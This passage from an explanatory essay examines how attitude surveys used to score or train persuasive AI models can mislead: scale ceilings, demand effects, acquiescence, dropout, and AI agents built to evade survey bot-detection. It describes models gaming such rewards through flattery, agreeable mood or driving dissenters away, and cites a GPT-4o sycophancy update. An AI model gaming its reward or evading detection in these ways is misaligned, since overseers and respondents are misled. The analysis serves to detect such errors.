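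A comparison with opponents in the control group removes this gain, but a reward based on one person's raw change includes it.

*The AI's Poker Face* (2026), which measured opinions before and after spoken conversations with an AI, gives further evidence that starting attitude matters for reasons other than the limits of the scale. In two of the three AI conditions, the effect was larger among people who initially disagreed with the AI. Where this pattern was stronger, each point lower on the first rating went with about a quarter of a point more persuasion. The third condition showed no clear relationship with starting opinion. A ceiling alone would not produce these results, because they remained largely stable when the researchers left out extreme opinions and when they used a statistical model designed for ratings with fixed limits. The two ratings had a correlation of 0.94 in the control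 group, so regression to the mean could explain little of the pattern.

Dalmiere and colleagues, whose preference optimization brought no detectable gain, also found that the differences between their five arms depended on starting attitudes (p < 0.001). Their estimates for people with low, middling and high starting attitudes are harder to use. These are in units of the study's own rating scale:

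| Comparison | Low start | Middle | High start | Difference between the arms' overall means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation training minus the model before it | 0.146 | 0.075 | 0.019 | 0.076 |
| Preference optimization minus imitation training | −0.238 | −0.121 | −0.029 | 0.007 |
| GPT-4 minus neutral sentences | 0.096 | 0.127 | 0.151 | −0.002 |

Only the first row agrees with the overall means. In the other two rows, the middle estimate should be close to zero but isn't. The estimates in the last row also rise with starting attitude, although the coefficient Dalmiere and colleagues report for GPT-4 implies they should fall. The labels or the calculation probably contain an error.

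The first row looks like a ceiling effect, with most of the benefit going to people who started low. But each starting attitude is an average over ten statements, so a person in the middle could have been at the top of the scale on some statements and at the bottom on others. The change in ratings also varied by topic, from 0.22 for statehood for Washington, DC and Puerto Rico to 0.02 for whether social media make people stupid. Dalmiere and colleagues suggest that people have more settled opinions on the topics that moved least, but differences in how far ratings could still rise could produce the same pattern.

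### Raw change and change as a share of headroom

Raw attitude change favors people and policies whose starting ratings leave more room for change. One possible correction is to divide each person's change by the largest change they could have made. On a scale that ends at 100, a rise from 40 to 58 would then count as 18/60, or 30% of the possible gain.

The averages for open models in the 2025 experiments seem to support this. The prediction for final ratings, 19.6 + 0.79 × the starting rating, implies a change of

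$$19.6 - 0.21 \times \text{start} = 0.21 \times \text{headroom} - 1.4$$

so people on average covered about a fifth of the distance to 100. Perhaps half of that slope is regression to the mean, if the correlation in the control group was about 0.9.

For individuals, though, dividing by headroom works badly when they start near the top of the scale. The table compares three invented respondents. Its last column gives each respondent's final rating minus the final rating predicted from their starting rating.

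| First rating | Final rating | Raw change | Share of headroom | Final minus predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 58 | +18 | +0.30 | +6.8 |
| 95 | 98 | +3 | +0.60 | +3.4 |
| 95 | 93 | −2 | −0.40 | −1.7 |

When the reward is the change divided by the headroom left on the scale, a move from 95 to 98 produces twice the reward of a move from 40 to 58, although a 3-point change may only reflect a less careful drag of the slider. If such slips have a standard deviation of 3 points, they add noise to the reward with a standard deviation of 0.6 for a respondent who started at 95 and 0.05 for one who started at 40. The first variance is 144 times the second, so one respondent who started at 95 adds as much noise to a batch as 144 who started at 40.

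The score is also lopsided. Someone who starts at 95 can score as low as −19 but no higher than +1, and the score is undefined for someone who starts at 100. When comparing whole groups, a developer can avoid most of these problems by dividing the group's mean change by its mean headroom. For single conversations, subtracting the expected change is safer because it corrects for the starting rating without magnifying the change.

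Group Relative Policy Optimization can undo much of the effect of clipping because it divides rewards by their group's standard deviation. In the example that starts from a mean of 95, the recorded gain of 2.8 points is 0.29 recorded standard deviations, close to the true value of 0.33 (5 points divided by a standard deviation of 15). But the method fails when nearly everyone is at the top of the scale. If seven of eight people stay at 100 and the eighth drops to 97, the eighth person's text gets a weight of about −2.6, the same as it would get for a much larger drop.

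### Coarse scales and round numbers

A scale with few steps adds a different kind of error. On a seven-point scale, neighboring answers are 16.7 points apart when converted to a 0 to 100 scale. A person whose attitude rises by 5 points has about a 30% chance of crossing into the next category, and if they do, the recorded rise is 16.7 points. Across many people with varied attitudes, the average recorded change is still about right.

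A coarser rating scale adds noise, because rounding to steps of width *w* adds a variance of about *w*²/12. With a residual standard deviation (σ) of 15 points, a seven-point scale would need about 10% more respondents than a fine slider, and a five-point scale about 23% more.

Some people use a 101-point slider like a coarse scale and choose 0, 50 or 100. If a third of respondents rounded this way, the average added variance would be about 70, and a comparison would need roughly 30% more people. Their ratings would also make a poor reward for single conversations, since a small change of mind would usually produce no reward and occasionally a reward of 50 points.

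Averaging several questions reduces both problems and makes the score more reliable. If people answer only 0, 50 or 100, averaging three questions gives seven possible scores instead of three. Hackenburg and colleagues also reverse-scored one of their three questions, so someone reaches 100 only by dragging two sliders all the way up and the third all the way down.

### Which corrections help

Randomly assigning people and issues gives candidates similar room to raise ratings on average, though single texts about different policies still aren't comparable. Subtracting the change expected for the policy and starting rating removes the average advantage of a low start, but it can't recover attitude change that goes beyond the end of the scale. With the 2025 prediction, someone who starts at 95 can exceed their predicted rating by at most about 5 points, while someone who starts at 40 can exceed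 theirs by almost 49.

A developer could reduce clipping more directly by recruiting only people who start below 80, though everyone turned away would still have to answer a short extra question. It is important to screen on the first rating, before assignment, because dropping people who finish at 100 would remove those whom the best candidate had persuaded.

A developer who keeps only undecided respondents could miss differences between candidates. *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026) tested AI persuaders on other AI models. When the target started out neutral, the success rates of the strongest and weakest persuaders differed by only 6.3 percentage points. The paper concludes that tests from neutral starting points understate how much the persuader's strength matters, because the target has no position to defend. People may not behave the same way as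 the AI targets.

The developer could instead have the model argue against whatever each person already thinks, so that each rating has at least 50 points of room to move toward the model's side. Regression to the mean would then favor the model in every conversation, so the developer would need a control group scored the same way to measure the size of the effect.

A finer scale reduces rounding, but respondents still can't answer beyond its ends. In *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) first used two questions about science funding and found only weak attitude change. They switched to seven 0 to 100 sliders in their next study, partly to reduce ceiling effects. In the main condition, people wrote a story about their own lives with an AI's help. Compared with reading an expert's story, this changed attitudes by 0.16 standard deviations in the first study and 0.54 in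 the second. But the second study was about satellite cybersecurity, where the researchers expected larger effects anyway, so the increase can't be credited to the sliders.

Questions that are harder to agree with fully are more likely to leave room for scores to rise. Many people who fully support a policy in principle won't fully support it if they have to give up something else they want. The new sliders included questions about spending priorities and opposing cuts. A long questionnaire doesn't help if all its questions are too easy to agree with. A simulation study, *Does our instrument include the right response options*, found that the share of people choosing the top answer, the number of answer categories and the number of questions with lopsided answers all matter.

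Statistical models can also estimate the attitude behind the answers. A Tobit model treats a rating of 100 as "100 or more" and uses the probability that the underlying attitude is above the limit, while taking other ratings at face value. Wang and Li extend this to before-and-after ratings, where either score may be clipped. The model assumes that underlying attitudes follow a bell curve. If people whose attitude is really at 93 choose 100 because it is a round number, the model treats their ratings as clipped and overstates the effect.

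Item response models instead assume that people give a higher answer when their attitude passes a threshold. *Guess what Another Analysis of the Schnall Johnson Data* (2014) explains a common version, the ordered logit. If β is a group's attitude and *c_k* is the threshold between answers *k* and *k* + 1, then

$$P(\text{answer above } k) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\beta - c_k)}}$$

Raising β by 0.5 lifts the share of people above a threshold from 50% to 62%, or from 90% to about 94%. The model treats these as the same amount of persuasion, even though the second barely changes the mean rating. (Liddell and Kruschke use the ordered probit, which replaces this curve with one based on the bell curve.)

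Both kinds of model need many answers, so they are better suited to comparing candidates than to rewarding single conversations. A developer could convert each rating to the logit scale and reward the change there, but a move from 90 to 95 would then count almost four times as much as one from 50 to 55. Accidental slider movements near the top would be magnified just as much. Dividing by headroom also magnifies these errors.

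## How a rating can rise without a change of mind

Real persuasion can go unmeasured at the ends of a scale, but a rating can also rise without any persuasion. Anna might move her slider from 40 to 55 because the chatbot was friendly and she wants to be polite, or because she now understands the question differently. An AI might also have filled in the survey for her.

These errors cancel when the developer compares scores, provided they raise every candidate's score by the same amount. They do more harm when a candidate's own words can cause them, because adding respondents doesn't average out the bias and training will increase it.

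Suppose the candidates' true persuasion effects have a spread of τ, and each score also contains a bias, unrelated to the true effect, with a spread of τ_b. If a developer picks the highest scorer, using so many respondents that noise no longer matters, the share of its measured lead that comes from bias is on average

$$\frac{\tau_b^2}{\tau^2+\tau_b^2}$$

With τ = 2 and τ_b = 1, that share is a fifth. The best of 20 candidates would score about 4.2 points above average, but only 3.3 of those points would come from persuasion. Retesting the winner on new people can show whether it was lucky, but not how much of its score came from politeness, because the new respondents would be just as polite as the first.

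Models can learn to exploit other kinds of human rating. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made the model flatter its users, and later said that a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed. So far, we can only infer that models might exploit attitude surveys in the same way. In 2025, Hackenburg and colleagues raised attitude change by using a reward model to choose replies, but they measured the gain with the same kind of rating, straight after the conversation, so we can't tell how much of it was persuasion. Dalmiere and colleagues trained a model on measured attitude change and found no detectable gain.

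### Answers meant to please

A demand effect occurs when people guess what a researcher hopes to find and answer accordingly. Mummolo and Peterson (2018), in *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, repeated five political science experiments with more than 12,000 people and told some of them the hypothesis in advance. In two of the surveys, some groups heard opposite hypotheses and others heard only a hint. Knowing the hypothesis didn't move the results toward it.

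Money sometimes changed people's answers. When Mummolo and Peterson offered a $0.25 bonus for answers that supported the hypothesis, one effect grew by 14 percentage points among workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk and another grew by about 5. The offer had no detectable effect on people recruited through the survey company Qualtrics, who also seemed less attentive.

Some participants work out an experiment's purpose without being told. Those who guessed correctly in one experiment showed effects about 6 points larger in the next, though the difference was within the margin of error. Mummolo and Peterson calculate that if the whole difference were real and due to demand, it would inflate an average effect by 2 to 3 points, for instance from 18 to 21. They conclude that this would matter only in studies of very small effects, but most differences between persuasion candidates are that small.

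de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2018), in *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*, deliberately changed what participants believed the researchers wanted, then used the answers to set limits on demand effects in 11 classic tasks. The limits averaged 0.13 standard deviations. On ratings with a standard deviation of 22 points, that is about 3 points. The evidence is extensive, since the 2017 working-paper version describes seven experiments with around 19,000 participants, but the tasks were laboratory games, not conversations about policy. A later review, de Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson's *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?*, concludes that good design is normally enough to deal with the problem.

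These results may be too reassuring for conversations with a chatbot. Mummolo and Peterson think online surveys are fairly safe because each person sees only one version of the experiment and never meets a researcher. But someone talking with a persuader knows after a message or two which answer it is arguing for, and may feel rude ignoring a polite and patient chatbot. The blog post *hey participants in survey experiments arent paying attention* (2019) also suggests that demand effects may be hard to find because respondents aren't paying attention. People who spend nine minutes in a conversation are probably more attentive.

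The best evidence from AI persuasion comes from Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, who showed some respondents the chatbot's instructions to change their opinion. This effectively revealed the hypothesis and reduced persuasion by about 7 points. If the chatbot's 13-point effect had come mainly from people trying to help the researchers, revealing the hypothesis should not have cut it roughly in half. But some respondents may have lowered their ratings to show they couldn't be manipulated, which would be a demand effect in the other direction.

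A developer would need to know whether demand effects raise one candidate's ratings more than another's. One test is to tell a random half of each arm what the experiment is for. If the leading candidate's lead is larger among those people, part of that lead probably depends on respondents' wish to cooperate. Detecting a 2-point change in the lead takes four times as many respondents as detecting a 2-point lead, which would cost about $29,000 at the middle price.

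### Agreeing with whatever the question says

Some people tend to agree with any statement, which psychologists call acquiescence. A pleasant conversation might strengthen this tendency. If a question asks whether a policy is a good idea, the extra agreement looks like more support for the policy.

Reversing some of the questions is the usual defense, and Hackenburg and colleagues reversed one of their three, which asked whether the policy was a bad idea. Suppose a respondent moves all three sliders up by *a* points without any change of mind. After reversing the third answer, the average changes by

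$$\frac{a+a-a}{3}=\frac{a}{3}$$

The reversed question therefore removes two-thirds of the error. If one candidate makes people 3 points more inclined to agree than another does, the remaining error still gives it a 1-point advantage, which is more than the reward model added for developer-trained models.

The separate answers can reveal this kind of error. Let *P* be the average rise on the two favorable questions and *R* the change on the unfavorable one before reversal. Real persuasion of *t* points raises the first and lowers the second, while acquiescence raises both. So *P* = *t* + *a* and *R* = *a* − *t*, which gives

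$$t=\frac{P-R}{2},\qquad a=\frac{P+R}{2}$$

If the favorable answers rise by 6 points and the unfavorable one falls by 4, real persuasion accounts for 5 points and acquiescence for 1. The ordinary three-question average would rise by 5.3.

Using *t* as the score gives the reversed question as much weight as the other two combined. This removes the shift completely, but if random errors on the questions are independent, their contribution to the variance rises by an eighth, and a comparison needs about 5% more respondents. A fourth question, also reversed, would avoid this increase.

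The formula assumes that real persuasion moves answers to all the questions equally. People might become more favorable to a policy while still thinking it a bad idea on balance, and the formula would count some of that change as acquiescence. This error affects all candidates in much the same way, so the formula is more useful for comparing them than for estimating acquiescence exactly.

### Old answers and new meanings

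The wish to appear consistent usually discourages people from changing their ratings, which may be why asking for a rating before the persuasion attempt shrank the effects in Jordan and colleagues' surveys by about 20%.

Asking people for a first rating could favor a candidate whose arguments made them less attached to that rating. Suppose two candidates would each raise ratings by 12 points if nobody had given a first rating. If people's tendency to stick to their first rating reduces one effect by 15% and the other by 25%, the measured effects are 10.2 and 9.0 points, a difference of 1.2 points between two equally persuasive candidates.

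A rating can also rise because people want to be consistent with what they said in the conversation. If Anna types "I suppose that's fair" during the chat, she may choose a higher rating a minute later to match. It is hard to say whether this is an error, since people sometimes persuade themselves by saying things aloud. If her rating is back at 40 a week later, the agreement was probably superficial.

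A developer could look for consistency effects by skipping the first rating for a random subset of respondents in each arm and checking whether the candidates' ranking stays the same. Each of those respondents gives about half as much information without a first rating.

Ratings can also change because the respondent now understands the question differently. When Anna first read that the government should tax sugary drinks, she may have imagined a tax that doubled their price. The chatbot then mentions a tax of a few pence, which she would have rated at 55 all along. She has learned something about the proposal, but her opinion of either tax hasn't changed.

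A rating can also rise because the person uses the scale differently. After discussing a ban on sugary drinks, Anna may find a tax moderate by comparison and rate it higher without liking it any better.

The published persuasion effects don't separate changes in attitude from changes in how people interpret the policy, because both move the slider in the same way. Hackenburg and colleagues asked respondents to explain in writing why their ratings had changed, and a developer could read a sample of such explanations to see whether people were still talking about the same policy. More specific questions would also help, since "a tax of 10 pence per can" leaves less to reinterpret than "a tax". Asking people afterwards to rate their original view again is less reliable, since half of those who changed their answer in Jordan and colleagues' surveys thought their view had stayed about the same.

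### People who stop reading or leave

Inattentive respondents mostly make candidates look more alike. Mummolo and Peterson point out that someone who ignores an experimental message is in effect untreated. If 20% of respondents ignore the persuader, a true lead of 2 points shrinks to a measured lead of 1.6, and detecting it takes about 1,380 people per arm instead of 883.

Inattention can also create a lead. Suppose a long-winded candidate tires 4% more people, who then answer carelessly and average 50. The candidate's mean rises by 0.04 × 15 = 0.6 points on a policy that attentive people rate at 35, and falls by the same amount on one they rate at 65, so a mixture of popular and unpopular policies cancels most of the error. Signs of careless answering are very short answering times and identical positions on all three sliders, including the reversed one.

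People who leave before the final rating are a more serious problem. Random assignment makes the arms comparable at the start, but if one candidate annoys its opponents so much that they quit, its average rating among those who remain will be higher. As an example of this problem, called differential attrition, Broockman and colleagues describe phone calls supporting Hillary Clinton that discourage Donald Trump's supporters from answering a later survey.

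In the 2025 experiments, between 1.72% and 3.53% of people dropped out after assignment, depending on the experiment and conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues found some evidence that the dropout rate differed between conditions. When they repeated their analyses using each person's starting rating in place of a missing final rating, the key results were substantively the same.

Even a small difference in dropout can matter to a developer. Suppose 1.3% more people leave one arm, and they would have finished 20 points below the rest. Their absence raises that arm's mean by

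$$0.013 \times 20 = 0.26 \text{ points}$$

That is about a third of the 0.80-point gain the reward model produced on developer-trained models in the third experiment. Recruiting more people wouldn't reduce it.

Filling in the starting ratings of people who left as their final ratings would correct only part of this bias. The people who stayed moved up by about 10 points on average, so if those who left had started from similar ratings, the method would place them about 10 points below the rest instead of 20. The method assumes that the conversation did not change their minds, but they may have left because it was pushing them the other way.

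A first rating lets researchers check whether the people who left had different views to begin with, which is one reason Broockman and colleagues recommend it. But in this example, the starting ratings would differ by at most 0.26 points, which is too little to detect with 2,000 people per arm because the standard error of that comparison is about 0.7 points. Comparing dropout rates is more sensitive, since rates of 4.0% and 2.7% differ by more than two standard errors in a sample of that size.

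The choice of replies may also affect how long people stay. In eight of nine comparisons in the 2025 experiments, respondents sent fewer messages on average when the reward model chose the replies. With the small Llama model, the average fell from 5.4 to 4.8. None of these respondents dropped out before giving a final rating, and some may have stopped because the chatbot had already convinced them.

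The developer also has to decide how to reward a training conversation that ends without a rating. If the developer discards it, the model isn't penalized for driving away people who disagree. Counting it as zero attitude change is safer, because the model then gets a below-average reward for each person who leaves.

### Answers from machines

A respondent may also be a computer program. In *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, Westwood (2025) built one that used OpenAI's o4-mini model to answer surveys as an invented person with a consistent age, income and political party. It passed 99.8% of 6,000 standard attention checks. Completing a survey cost about $0.05, while a typical survey might pay $1.50.

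Careless people and simple bots mostly add noise, but Westwood's program also produced demand effects. He gave it one of the experiments Mummolo and Peterson had used, about whether the US should attack a country developing nuclear weapons. The program correctly guessed the hypothesis, that people are less willing to attack a democracy, in more than 84% of trials. Its support for an attack was 34 percentage points lower when the country was a democracy, compared with about 9 points lower among Mummolo and Peterson's human respondents. In a second experiment, on welfare, the program exaggerated the effect by only 3 points.

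If 4% of a developer's respondents were programs like this, and one candidate moved them 20 points further than another, its average measured change would be 0.8 points higher. Part of the reward would then come from arguments that work on language models, which is the same problem as training against a simulated listener.

Researchers disagree about how many survey respondents are AI. Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, tried 12 detection tests on AI agents and on people who took the survey in person. They kept the five tests that flagged many agents but few people, then used them on seven platforms.

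| Source of responses | Number | Failed at least one of the five tests |
|---|---|---|
| People tested in person | 211 | 2.4% |
| Prolific | 200 | 6.0% |
| Verasight | 105 | 8.6% |
| CloudResearch Connect | 205 | 10.8% |
| Cint Theorem | 76 | 11.8% |
| Clickworker | 105 | 14.3% |
| Qualtrics | 102 | 19.6% |
| Mechanical Turk, through CloudResearch | 100 | 41.0% |

The difference between the Prolific sample and the people tested in person could be due to chance. Failing doesn't prove that a response came from an AI, because people who look up answers or paste in text can fail too. But the flagged responses distorted the results. On a question about whether it is ethical to use AI to complete surveys, the Mechanical Turk sample was significantly more accepting than the people tested in person until Zhang and colleagues removed the failed responses.

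Other researchers think the danger is smaller. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, argue that keeping up a false identity on a panel that tracks its members over time is much harder than passing the checks in one survey, and that nobody has demonstrated it. One of them works for Prolific and another used to advise it. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* describes a study, funded by Prolific, that flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies, compared with about 16% of 400 from Mechanical Turk. Westwood objected that Prolific has a financial stake in the result and hasn't let outsiders test its detection tool.

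Suspicious data can have causes other than bots. *Online behavioral studies are vulnerable to agentic AI* acknowledges that the response patterns its authors had taken as signs of bots on Prolific weren't enough to show that bots were present. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*, the researcher Litman found that many apparent bots were people in other countries who spoke little English and filled in surveys for money. For a developer, these people are nearly as bad as bots, because they can't be persuaded by arguments they don't understand.

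Persuasion studies have an advantage in catching automated respondents because participants have to type. Typing patterns were the most effective single test in Zhang and colleagues' study, flagging every commercial agent working without human help and none of the people tested in person. Agents that outside experts built to evade detection also failed, except for one whose designer knew all the tests. That agent took 22.5 minutes per survey and cost $6.23 to run, for a payment of $1. A developer should therefore keep the tests secret and change them often.

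The tests are less likely to catch a person who uses AI for only some of the answers. An article from Stanford Graduate School of Business reports that asking people not to use AI can reduce the number who use it, and that software can block copying and pasting.

### Checks outside the reward

A developer can look for all these errors with measurements that training never uses. Keeping them separate matters because a model can learn to satisfy any measurement that becomes part of its reward.

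The quickest check is to have people also rate a second policy that the conversation didn't mention. An argument for a sugar tax shouldn't increase support for a new railway line. If one candidate raises both ratings, it has probably put people in a more agreeable mood. The extra question takes a few seconds, but the developer has to make sure the second policy is unrelated to the first.

In the 2025 experiments, the control conversations were about subjects such as cats, phones and homework. Comparing ratings against these controls removes the effects that any chat with an AI has on ratings, including the effect of boredom. It can't remove the effect of participants politely agreeing with the chatbot about the policy, because the control chatbot took no position on it.

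Varying the final questions makes it harder for a model to learn tricks that work on one question's wording. The developer could write 20 questions about each policy and draw three at random after the conversation. Different questions have different average answers, so each candidate should get the same mix of questions.

Ratings from delayed surveys are harder to raise without changing minds. In the canvassing experiments that Broockman and colleagues discuss, the later survey appears to have nothing to do with the visit, so voters have no obvious reason to please the canvasser. A developer could have a separate team invite respondents to a general opinion survey a month later, without mentioning the chatbot. By then, respondents should no longer be answering out of politeness toward the chatbot.

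The drawback of a later survey is a much weaker signal. After a month, 36 to 42% of the effect of a GPT-4o conversation remained. If the lead between two candidates faded as fast, 2 points would become 0.7 or 0.8, and detecting it would take 5,000 to 6,800 people per arm who answered the later survey. The part that disappears isn't necessarily an error, since people also forget good arguments. Hackenburg and colleagues ran the one-month follow-up after their first experiment, before they had used the reward model, so it can't show whether the reward model's gain lasted.

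Another option is to measure behavior, especially when it requires the respondent to give something up. In 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues had an AI and professional fundraisers each try to persuade people to give real money to Save the Children. The AI was more than three times as effective as the fundraisers. Few people would give away money just to help a researcher confirm a hypothesis, so demand effects probably don't explain so large a difference. But a persuader could raise donations by making people feel guilty, without changing what they think of the charity.

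When ratings and behavior disagree, the reason may be unclear. The 2026 study of petitions and other political actions found no evidence that the AI versions that changed attitudes most also produced the most action. Some of the attitude change might not have been real, or people might have changed their minds and still not thought a petition was worth signing.
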